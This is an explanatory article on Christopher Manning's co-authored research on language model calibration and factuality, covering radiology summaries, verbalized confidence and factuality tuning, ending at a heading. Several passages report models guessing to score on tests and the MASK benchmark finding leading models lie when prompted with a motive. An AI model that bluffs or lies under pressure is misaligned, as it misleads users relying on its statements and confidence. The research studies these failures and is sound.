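# Christopher Manning's co-authored research on language model factuality and calibration

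## What calibration and factuality mean, and Manning's part in the research

Christopher Manning is a professor of linguistics and computer science at Stanford University, where he founded the natural language processing group. Since 2019 he has co-authored several papers on whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, state true things, and whether people can rely on the confidence given with their answers. Two papers from 2023 are central to this work. One compares ways of getting a usable confidence score from a chatbot, including asking for one. The other trains a model, without human fact-checkers, to make fewer false claims. An earlier paper is about summaries of X-ray reports, and a later one tests commercial legal research tools for hallucination.

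### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers repeatedly adjust the model on a very large body of text so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Neither pre-training nor this way of generating answers includes a check on whether the text is true.

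*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the consequence by asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always answered "idk, probably Paris?" would nearly always be right. It would still do badly in pre-training, because the training text mostly words the answer differently, and the penalty for a piece of text grows as the model's probability for it shrinks. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 2.3 for a one-in-ten wording and about 13.8 for a one-in-a-million wording. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, some of them wrong, scores better. When asked about something its training text hardly covered, such a model still has many fluent, plausible continuations to draw from.

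Testing adds to the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students facing a hard exam. Under the usual grading, a guess can earn a point but admitting ignorance cannot, so developers who optimize for test scores end up with models that guess. The false statements these models present as fact are usually called hallucinations. The legal study uses a wider definition, which also covers a citation that does not support the claim it is cited for.

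A pre-trained model only continues text, so companies train it further to behave like an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of several answers they prefer. Developers typically train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point.

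Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Just Ask for Calibration* that RLHF encourages a model to put its probability on the most preferred answer, whereas pre-training pushes it to match how often each answer occurs. Suppose a pre-trained model gives its favorite answer 70% on each of a hundred questions and is right on seventy of them. If further training raises that probability to 99% on every question but the model is still right on seventy, its probabilities no longer show how likely it is to be right.

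### Calibration, factuality and honesty

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain. A language model's confidence may be the conditional probability it assigns to an answer given the question, or a verbalized confidence, which it writes out as a number or a phrase such as "highly likely".

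Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, compute it by sorting answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size. If *x* is the average confidence in a group and *y* is the share of its answers that are correct, the ECE is the average of |*y* − *x*| over the groups, and a score of zero is perfect.

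Factuality is the share of a text's claims that are correct. A tour guide who makes twenty checkable statements about a cathedral and gets eighteen right scores 90%. The score doesn't depend on how much the guide says, so a guide who states one safe fact and nothing else scores 100%.

A system can have one of these properties without the other. Tian and Mitchell point out in their calibration paper that a system guessing at random on yes-or-no questions and always reporting 50% confidence has a perfect ECE, though it is wrong half the time. A quiz player who gets 80% of answers right but claims 99% certainty on each is mostly right but overconfident by 19 percentage points.

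*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the calibration of two OpenAI models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time. The older GPT-3.5 was far more overconfident, and was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. The more capable model was also better calibrated here, but accuracy is not a reliable guide to calibration. Across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task.

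Honesty, by contrast, means saying what one believes. Somebody who misremembers a date and repeats it in good faith is wrong but honest. *Truthful AI* (2021) draws the same distinction for machines, treating truthfulness as a relation between a system's statements and the world, and honesty as a relation between its statements and its beliefs. This notion of honesty is hard to apply to language models because it is unclear whether they have beliefs and how anyone would read them. Interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, can sometimes determine what it assesses to be true. Where they cannot, honesty has no operational definition, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

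Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, avoid this problem by treating a belief as an answer that stays consistent when the model is not under pressure. They give a model a prompt with a motive to say something false about a fact, ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and count a lie when the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral ones. On 1,500 such cases, none of the leading models of early 2025 was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Newer models may score differently, but the result still shows that a model can become more knowledgeable without becoming more honest.

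Calibration and factuality are still evidence about honesty. If a model's stated confidence rises and falls with its accuracy, its reports carry information about its reliability, as one would expect from an honest speaker but not from a habitual bluffer. However, an honest model with bad information makes many false claims, and a model might report its confidence faithfully on trivia questions and still lie when a prompt gives it a motive. Kadavath and colleagues, who use "honesty" as an umbrella term that includes truthfulness and calibration, acknowledge that they did not address the possibility of models learning to deceive.

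### Who did the work

Katherine Tian and Eric Mitchell share first authorship of both 2023 papers as equal contributors. Manning and Chelsea Finn, also of Stanford, are in the last two places on each author list, where senior researchers usually appear. Manning is last on the calibration paper, and Finn is last on the factuality paper. The findings are the teams' joint work, and neither paper credits a specific result to Manning alone.

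Manning's role as a supervisor is clearer for some co-authors than for others. He lists Mitchell's 2024 thesis in *Christopher Manning and Ph.D. Students' Dissertations* and names no co-adviser. The list also includes Yuhao Zhang, first author of the radiology paper, whom Manning advised with Curtis Langlotz. Tian is not on the list. The calibration paper gives a Harvard College email address for her, and the factuality paper gives a Stanford one.

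Manning, Mitchell and Finn also worked together on direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The factuality paper depends on this method. Manning's Stanford home page describes a long career spent mostly on topics other than factuality and calibration, including word vectors, parsing and machine translation.

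### An early attempt: X-ray reports

This line of research begins with *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Radiologists list their findings from a chest X-ray and then condense them into a short summary. Neural networks could already draft such summaries, but earlier work had found factual errors or inconsistencies in about 30% of them.

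Part of the problem was the standard metric, ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. In one example, the radiologist had noted a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and fluid around both lungs. A summary that stated there was no pneumothorax scored 0.77 because nearly all its words matched, while a correct summary in different words scored 0.44.

To fix this, the team compared the facts in the two summaries. They ran both through CheXpert, an existing rule-based program that records whether a radiology text reports each of a set of conditions, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. The factual score is the share of conditions on which the two records agree, so missing a condition lowers the score as much as inventing one. For example, if the radiologist's summary reports pneumothorax and fluid but no edema, and the machine's reports only fluid, they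 agree on two of the three conditions and the score is two thirds.

Training then used this score as a reward. For each report, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always choosing the most likely next word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it received a higher reward than the other summary, and less probable if it received a lower one. The full method combined the factual reward with a ROUGE reward and with ordinary training on human-written summaries, which kept the language readable.

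The researchers used about 131,000 reports from Stanford's hospital and 140,000 from Rhode Island Hospital. They measured correctness with a factual F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed conditions and false alarms.

| Training | Stanford | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 55.9 | 69.3 |
| With ROUGE reward | 63.2 | 73.3 |
| With factual reward | 65.9 | 75.4 |
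| With both rewards | 64.5 | 74.8 |

The gains are substantial, but the second row shows that rewarding word overlap alone produced most of them. This surprised the researchers, given how poorly ROUGE separates true summaries from false ones. The factual reward added another one to three points. The gains were also uneven across conditions. With both rewards, the Stanford score for pneumothorax rose from 69.5 to 82.9, while the score for pneumonia barely changed.

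Two radiologists then ranked summaries of 50 Stanford cases without knowing their source. They judged the new model's summary more correct than the older model's in 31% of comparisons and less correct in 14%, with ties in the rest. Against the human summaries, it was at least as correct in 72% of comparisons. The new model was less fluent than the older one, which often wrote "no significant interval change" regardless of the findings. The sample was small, but the radiologists' rankings agreed with the automatic scores.

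The method needs a narrow field such as chest X-ray reports, where a program can recognize the short list of conditions covered and a radiologist has already written a correct summary to compare against. A biography or an answer to a medical question lacks these features, and Zhang and colleagues left open-ended text as an unsolved problem. The 2023 factuality paper addresses this problem by splitting longer answers into single checkable claims.

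### What researchers knew about confidence before the 2023 papers

Researchers had found good calibration in pre-trained models before 2023. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) reported it in BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, on data similar to their training data. Kadavath and colleagues extended the finding to much larger models, with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When a multiple-choice question labeled its options with letters, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters matched their accuracy well. The format mattered a great deal, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

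For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. The probability the model gave to "true" was reasonably calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and poorly calibrated without them.

They looked only briefly at models after RLHF. These models seemed very poorly calibrated, but a single correction, temperature scaling, largely fixed this on three separate tests. Temperature scaling flattens all the probabilities by the same rule. At the setting they used, a 99-to-1 split between two options becomes roughly 86 to 14. They warned that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways this kind of adjustment could not fix.

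OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) showed the same effect in a leading commercial model. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4's confidence tracked its accuracy closely after pre-training and much less well after post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the model had not become less capable. RLHF also greatly improved its performance on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, so outsiders could not tell which step had weakened the calibration.

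*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one open model, Mistral-7B: the pre-trained original, one also trained to imitate example answers, and one that had then gone through DPO as well. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This points to training on preferences as the cause, and DPO, which Manning and his co-authors helped to invent, also has the weakness that their calibration paper tries to work around.

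A further obstacle for chatbot users in 2023 was that many of the most popular models did not reveal their token probabilities. Having a model state its confidence in words would avoid that problem. Kadavath and colleagues had tried training a model to state its confidence as a percentage. They moved on after seeing no major gains in early experiments, but thought the idea was worth revisiting. Tian, Mitchell and their co-authors returned to it a year later, without training the models to state their confidence.

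## Asking a model how confident it is

Tian and colleagues presented *Just Ask for Calibration* at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in December 2023. They wanted confidence scores good enough for people to skip or double-check a model's least certain answers. They tested five chat models trained with RLHF: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat.

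### How the experiment worked

The researchers took questions with short factual answers from three existing tests: 1,000 from TriviaQA, written by trivia enthusiasts; 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions; and all 817 from TruthfulQA. Matching answers word for word would have marked many correct ones wrong, so they had a model judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. They used GPT-3.5 for SciQ and TruthfulQA, and GPT-4 for TriviaQA, where GPT-3.5's judgments differed too often from a human grader's.

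The baseline measured confidence by how often the model repeated an answer. The researchers put each question to the model ten times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and kept the most common one. If seven of the ten agreed, the confidence was 70%. This estimates how likely the model is to give that answer to the question, without access to its token probabilities. Doubling the number of samples for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference.

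The researchers also tried Kadavath and colleagues' method, in which a model judges whether its own answer is true. They again estimated the probability of "true" by sampling.

The remaining methods asked the model to state its confidence, with no extra training. The simplest prompt asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. Other prompts asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability. In two-stage versions, the model answered first and gave its probability in a second message. One of these used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers.

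The model could also choose a phrase from a list running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". The researchers converted the phrases to numbers in two ways. One used a social media survey in which 123 people said what probability such phrases suggested to them. The other used the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions, so if 60% of its "likely" answers there had been right, "likely" counted as 60%.

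### How to score a confidence

The researchers weighted each group of answers by its size when calculating ECE. The standard formula sums (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − average confidence| over all groups, where *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total number of answers.

In a made-up example, a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 90%, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 50%, and 12 of them (30%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.20. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14.

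A second model that also gets 60 answers right, but always reports 60% confidence, has an ECE of zero. It looks better by this measure, but its confidence is the same for every answer, so it can't help a user decide which ones to check. The system that always reports 50% on coin-flip guesses gets its perfect score the same way.

It is harder to get a good Brier score this way. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. In the example, the first model, which is more informative, scores better than the second, at 0.202 against 0.240. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

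The paper's third measure, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve (AUC), is the average accuracy across every possible cutoff when a user keeps only the most confident answers. Keeping the first model's top 60 answers gives 80% accuracy, and keeping all 100 gives 60%. Its AUC is about 0.75. The second model gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUC is 0.60. A higher AUC is better, but a model can raise it by answering more questions correctly as well as by ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones more often.

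The researchers also reported results after temperature scaling, the correction Kadavath and colleagues had used. Temperature scaling raises each probability to a power β and rescales the results to add to one. With β = 0.5, a 90-to-10 split between right and wrong becomes 75 to 25. The researchers chose β using a fifth of the questions and measured its effect on the rest. The correction requires graded answers, and it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence.

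### What the experiment found

Stated confidence usually had a lower ECE than agreement among samples, especially when the model offered several guesses.

| Model and test | Ten samples | One stated guess | Four stated guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
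| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking a model for four guesses cut calibration error by 47% to 75% compared with sampling. The idea came from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. However, GPT-4 was better calibrated on TriviaQA with a single guess.

The extra guesses seem to have worked mainly by lowering the model's stated confidence. When GPT-3.5 gave four guesses instead of one, its ECE on SciQ fell from 0.234 to 0.065, but its AUC rose only from 0.744 to 0.763. On TruthfulQA, its AUC fell from 0.545 to 0.455. Temperature scaling alone reduced the single-guess ECE on SciQ to 0.084, so a user with some graded answers could have gotten most of the benefit without asking for more guesses.

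Chain-of-thought prompting did not noticeably improve calibration. With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, it gave an ECE of 0.110, slightly better than the same two-stage prompt without reasoning (0.131) but worse than asking for a guess and a probability together (0.068).

Phrases worked about as well as numbers. GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA fell from 0.241 with the survey values to 0.082, its best result on that test, when the researchers instead set the value of each phrase from graded answers.

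### Weaknesses in the comparison

Ten samples only roughly approximate the model's real probabilities, because they give confidence in steps of ten percentage points. For the Claude models, the researchers also kept a default setting that excludes less likely tokens. This tends to make samples agree more often than the full probabilities imply, so the baseline looks more overconfident. Beating this baseline does not show that stated confidence is better than token probabilities. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that methods based on token probabilities are generally better calibrated than stated confidence. For users who could not see those probabilities, though, the realistic alternative was sampling, which took ten queries instead of one.

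For some models, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling but also a lower AUC. With a single stated guess on TriviaQA, Claude 1's ECE improved from 0.074 to 0.049, while its AUC fell from 0.915 to 0.839. Llama-2-70B-Chat's ECE improved from 0.151 to 0.071, and its AUC fell from 0.865 to 0.793. A user who kept only the most confident answers would have done better with sampling. Part of the difference may come from sampling's higher accuracy, because that method chose the most common of ten answers. On SciQ, Claude 1's stated confidence also had a worse ECE.

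Errors on TruthfulQA stayed large even with four guesses, ranging from 0.198 for GPT-4 to 0.372 for Claude 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose less confident phrases on this test than on the other two, but remained overconfident.

The experiment covered only short factual answers, and Tian and colleagues left open whether the result would hold for reasoning or arithmetic. They also suggested breaking longer texts into short questions, which they later did in their factuality paper to use a model's confidence as a training signal.

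### Later tests on reasoning problems

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested models' stated confidence on eight sets of problems, including arithmetic, law and business ethics. The models mostly reported confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. With a plain prompt, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4.

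They also measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Unlike the AUC above, it measures only the ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. GPT-4 averaged 0.627. On one set of school math problems, it got 93.6% right with chain-of-thought prompting and gave 100% confidence for every answer. Its ECE was therefore low, at 0.064, but its confidence scores couldn't be used to tell which answers were wrong.

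With GPT-3.5 on five of the problem sets, asking for several guesses gave an average ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.652. Agreement among five chain-of-thought answers gave a similar ECE, 0.187, but a better AUROC, 0.730. The difference in AUROC was largest on the school math problems, where agreement reached 0.927. Calculations tend to go wrong in different ways, so disagreement among samples is a useful sign of error. The advantage of stated confidence on factual questions therefore did not fully carry over to reasoning.

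### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reasoning models learn to write out long chains of thought before answering. Their training typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

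*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

A correct answer with full confidence earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, *p*², by reporting *p* as its confidence. Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. Under a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 20% chance of being right would score about −0.30 on average, even if the model stated its confidence correctly. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0, so the model would do better not to try to answer hard questions correctly.

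The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The ECE was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. In a separate run on math problems, the new reward gave an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary reward. When the models trained on HotpotQA were tested on six sets of different questions, the new reward gave an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46, which is still a large error.

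The reward mattered much more than the prompt. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B, an existing reasoning model, and found that ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. Before the training, fewer than 5% of the model's answers had a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning only adjusts a model based on what it tries, so this one had little chance to learn when low confidence would be rewarded. They propose first training the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. Damani and colleagues did see AUROC rise on HotpotQA, from 0.54 before training to 0.69 after. They started from a model that had only been pre-trained,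 which may explain the difference.

Such training may also teach a narrower skill than self-knowledge. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. In other subjects, they tracked how consistently the model gave the same answer, so a model could still report high confidence in an error it makes every time.

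A model may already contain the information needed to state its confidence more accurately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to the pattern that governs their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this internal estimate substantially reduced calibration error.

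### How current models do

The best recent models can give useful confidence estimates on short, well-defined tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, but five models scored worse than the random baseline. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of the newer models.

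*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared 19 language models on labeling texts for social science research. The median expected calibration error was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Sonnet 5. The other 16 models all had errors above 0.157.

Models are still overconfident on harder tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions as agents. GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. In one condition, its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right.

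Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard covers 2,500 expert-level questions. It reports root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does. When the test launched, models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. The most accurate model now listed gets 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39%, and the second most accurate gets 46.5% right with an error of 20%. The early figures partly reflect the test's design, because contributors had to submit questions that leading models failed. Higher accuracy also lowers the calibration error of a model that always claims to be nearly certain.

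In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) set a more difficult task, forecasting success before any attempt. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Across the 87 that remained after checks, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, but the AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts were better than chance at ranking the conjectures it settled above those it didn't. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these forecasts to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed.

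Whether stated confidence beats sampling now depends on the model. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on six tests of reasoning, coding and image questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence had lower ECE and higher AUROC on all six. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, sampling had higher AUROC on all six and lower ECE on five. They found that sampling is still better at separating right answers from wrong ones on short factual questions, like those in the 2023 paper.

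### Asking for several answers to get variety

Manning also co-authored *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), which uses a similar prompt to get less typical responses from a model. After RLHF, a chatbot asked for a joke many times tends to return the same few jokes. The paper attributes this partly to typicality bias: the people who rate answers prefer familiar-sounding text, and training on their ratings pushes the model toward it. The paper proposes asking instead for, say, five jokes with a probability for each. These probabilities are not confidence scores in the sense used above, because a joke can't be right or wrong.

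It is not clear how much the probabilities contribute. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) judged *Verbalized Sampling* similar to, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the simpler request and 87.2% with *Verbalized Sampling*. A small Llama model had 92.4% coverage with the simpler request and 93.8% with *Verbalized Sampling*.

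## Training a model to make fewer false claims

Human fact-checking is slow and expensive. Tian and colleagues, in their factuality paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, cite earlier figures of about nine minutes to check one machine-written biography and about $2,000 to check 505. Their method, factuality tuning, instead uses automatic estimates of truthfulness. One estimate comes from Wikipedia and the other from a model's own confidence, so the second depends on models being reasonably well calibrated.

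### Sampling answers and scoring their claims

The researchers trained models on two tasks: writing a short biography of a well-known person and answering questions about a medical condition. They sampled ten answers for each biography prompt and six for each medical question from Llama-1-7B, a pre-trained model with seven billion parameters. GPT-3.5 then split every answer into atomic claims, such as a birth year or a symptom.

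The first way to score an answer is FactScore, which measures the share of its claims that the relevant Wikipedia article supports. A small model trained for fact-checking judges each claim. This method only works for subjects with a reliable reference text.

The second score needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, which has to be unambiguous. The claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello should become "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" If the question were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", a model might answer "basketball" half the time, which would lower its measured confidence about the instrument. Llama-1-7B then answers each question 20 times, and agreement among its answers measures its confidence, as in the calibration paper's baseline.

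Suppose 14 of the 20 answers put Yo-Yo Ma's birth in 1955 and six put it in 1953, giving probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The maximum confidence is 0.7. The expected confidence is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, the chance that a well-calibrated model is right if it samples its answer. Such a model outputs 1955 in 70% of samples and is right in 70% of those cases, and it outputs 1953 in the other 30% and is right in 30% of those. Averaging either confidence measure over all the claims gives the answer's score.

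Both versions score the question regardless of which answer the text gave, so a biography that says 1953 gets the same score as one that says 1955. Training on this score can therefore teach a model to include subjects where its confidence is high and leave out those where it is low, but not to choose the likelier year. The score also misses consistent errors, since 20 identical wrong answers earn a perfect 1.0.

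### Training on pairs of answers

For each prompt, the researchers compared every pair of answers and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, dropping ties. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so the 288 people in the training set yielded at most 12,960 pairs. The researchers first trained the model to imitate all the sampled answers, including the low-scoring ones. This supervised fine-tuning also produced the baseline for later comparisons. They then trained the model on the pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO).

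For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β log [π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*)] ),

averaged over all pairs. Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began. Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. With a larger β, a smaller shift is enough, so the model stays closer to its starting point.

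At the start of training, the two copies assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the other's, the difference is log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

The formula follows from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to get a high reward while staying close to the starting model. In the best solution, β times the log-ratio equals the reward, apart from a constant that is the same for both answers and cancels out. DPO can therefore use the log-ratio in place of a separate reward model. The finished model answers in the normal way, without using the truthfulness scores.

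### What factuality tuning achieved

The full data covered 463 people and 295 medical conditions, and the researchers set aside 125 of the people and 100 of the conditions for testing. They measured the results with FactScore and had GPT-3.5 check that the medical claims were relevant to the question. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own RLHF version of that model.

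| Model | Biographies: claims correct | Correct / incorrect per answer | Medical: claims correct | Correct / incorrect per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 77.4% | 21.4 / 6.3 | 61.9% | 9.6 / 6.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 68.7% | 13.5 / 6.5 | 62.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 |
| Tuned with FactScore | 88.0% | 19.3 / 2.8 | 80.9% | 13.3 / 3.0 |
| Tuned with maximum confidence | 78.3% | 11.7 / 3.5 | 70.6% | 12.9 / 5.3 |
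| Tuned with expected confidence | 79.7% | 12.7 / 3.7 | 71.0% | 12.8 / 5.2 |

FactScore tuning cut the error rate by about 47% on biographies (from 22.6% to 12.0%) and 50% on medical questions, compared with Llama-2-Chat. The abstract gives the same medical figure but 53% for biographies, which does not match the paper's table. Tian and colleagues' first version, from November 2023, reported reductions of 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions, using a smaller set of 355 people and 200 medical conditions.

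Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant, though, while the tuned models had trained on the same kinds of question as the test. A company would more likely start from a chatbot it already has. When the researchers tuned Llama-2-Chat with FactScore, its accuracy rose only to 82.1% on biographies and 66.7% on medical questions. Tuning it with the reference-free scores raised accuracy by about two points at most. When the chatbot was trained on one task and tested on the other, it scored 79.6% on biographies and 63.5% on medical questions, so little of the gain carried over to new kinds of question.

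The reference-free method also made some answers less informative. With Llama-1, correct claims per biography fell from 13.5 after supervised fine-tuning to 9.7 with maximum confidence and 10.8 with expected confidence. Incorrect claims fell more, from 6.5 to 2.4 and 3.3, so the share of correct claims still rose. FactScore tuning reached about the same accuracy with 14.5 correct claims per biography, but GPT-4 judged its output more fluent than the supervised baseline's in only 33% of 100 comparisons, compared with 75% and 80% for the two reference-free versions. The first version of the paper describes the tuned biographies as plainer, less conversational and sometimes out of chronological order.

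FactScore supplied both the training signal and the test, so the model might have learned to raise its score without becoming more accurate. To check, human raters compared 25 outputs per model against Wikipedia. By their count, tuning raised accuracy from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions. Accuracy did improve, but the gain on medical questions was 18 points by the human count and 27 by FactScore. The human figures are identical in both versions of the paper, so they probably describe models trained on the earlier, smaller dataset.

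### Whether factuality comes from pre-training or fine-tuning

Factuality tuning changes which of its possible statements a model makes and is not meant to add new facts, so its success depends on what the model learned in pre-training. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which Manning co-authored, directly tested what pre-training and fine-tuning each contribute. It combined the pre-training of one model with the fine-tuning of another of a different size, without any new training.

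For each possible next token, they took the log-probability from a large pre-trained model and added the change that fine-tuning had made to a small model's log-probability. If fine-tuning had doubled the small model's probability for "Paris", the method doubles the large model's probability for it, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The change in the small model's log-probability is the same log-ratio that appears in the DPO loss. Swapping the model sizes combines small-scale pre-training with large-scale fine-tuning.

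Manning and his co-authors combined pre-training and fine-tuning at different scales in three model families, Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon, and tested them on 256 prompts from each of two collections of user questions. GPT-4 counted factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied. Combining a large pre-trained model with small-scale fine-tuning achieved nearly 70% of the factuality gain from replacing the small fine-tuned model with the large one. Increasing only the scale of fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness.

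The result depends on GPT-4's fact-checking. On 100 answers, GPT-4 and crowdworkers agreed only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained any error, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This suggests that GPT-4 is more reliable than hurried human raters, but its ratings are still noisy.

### How ordinary fine-tuning adds false claims

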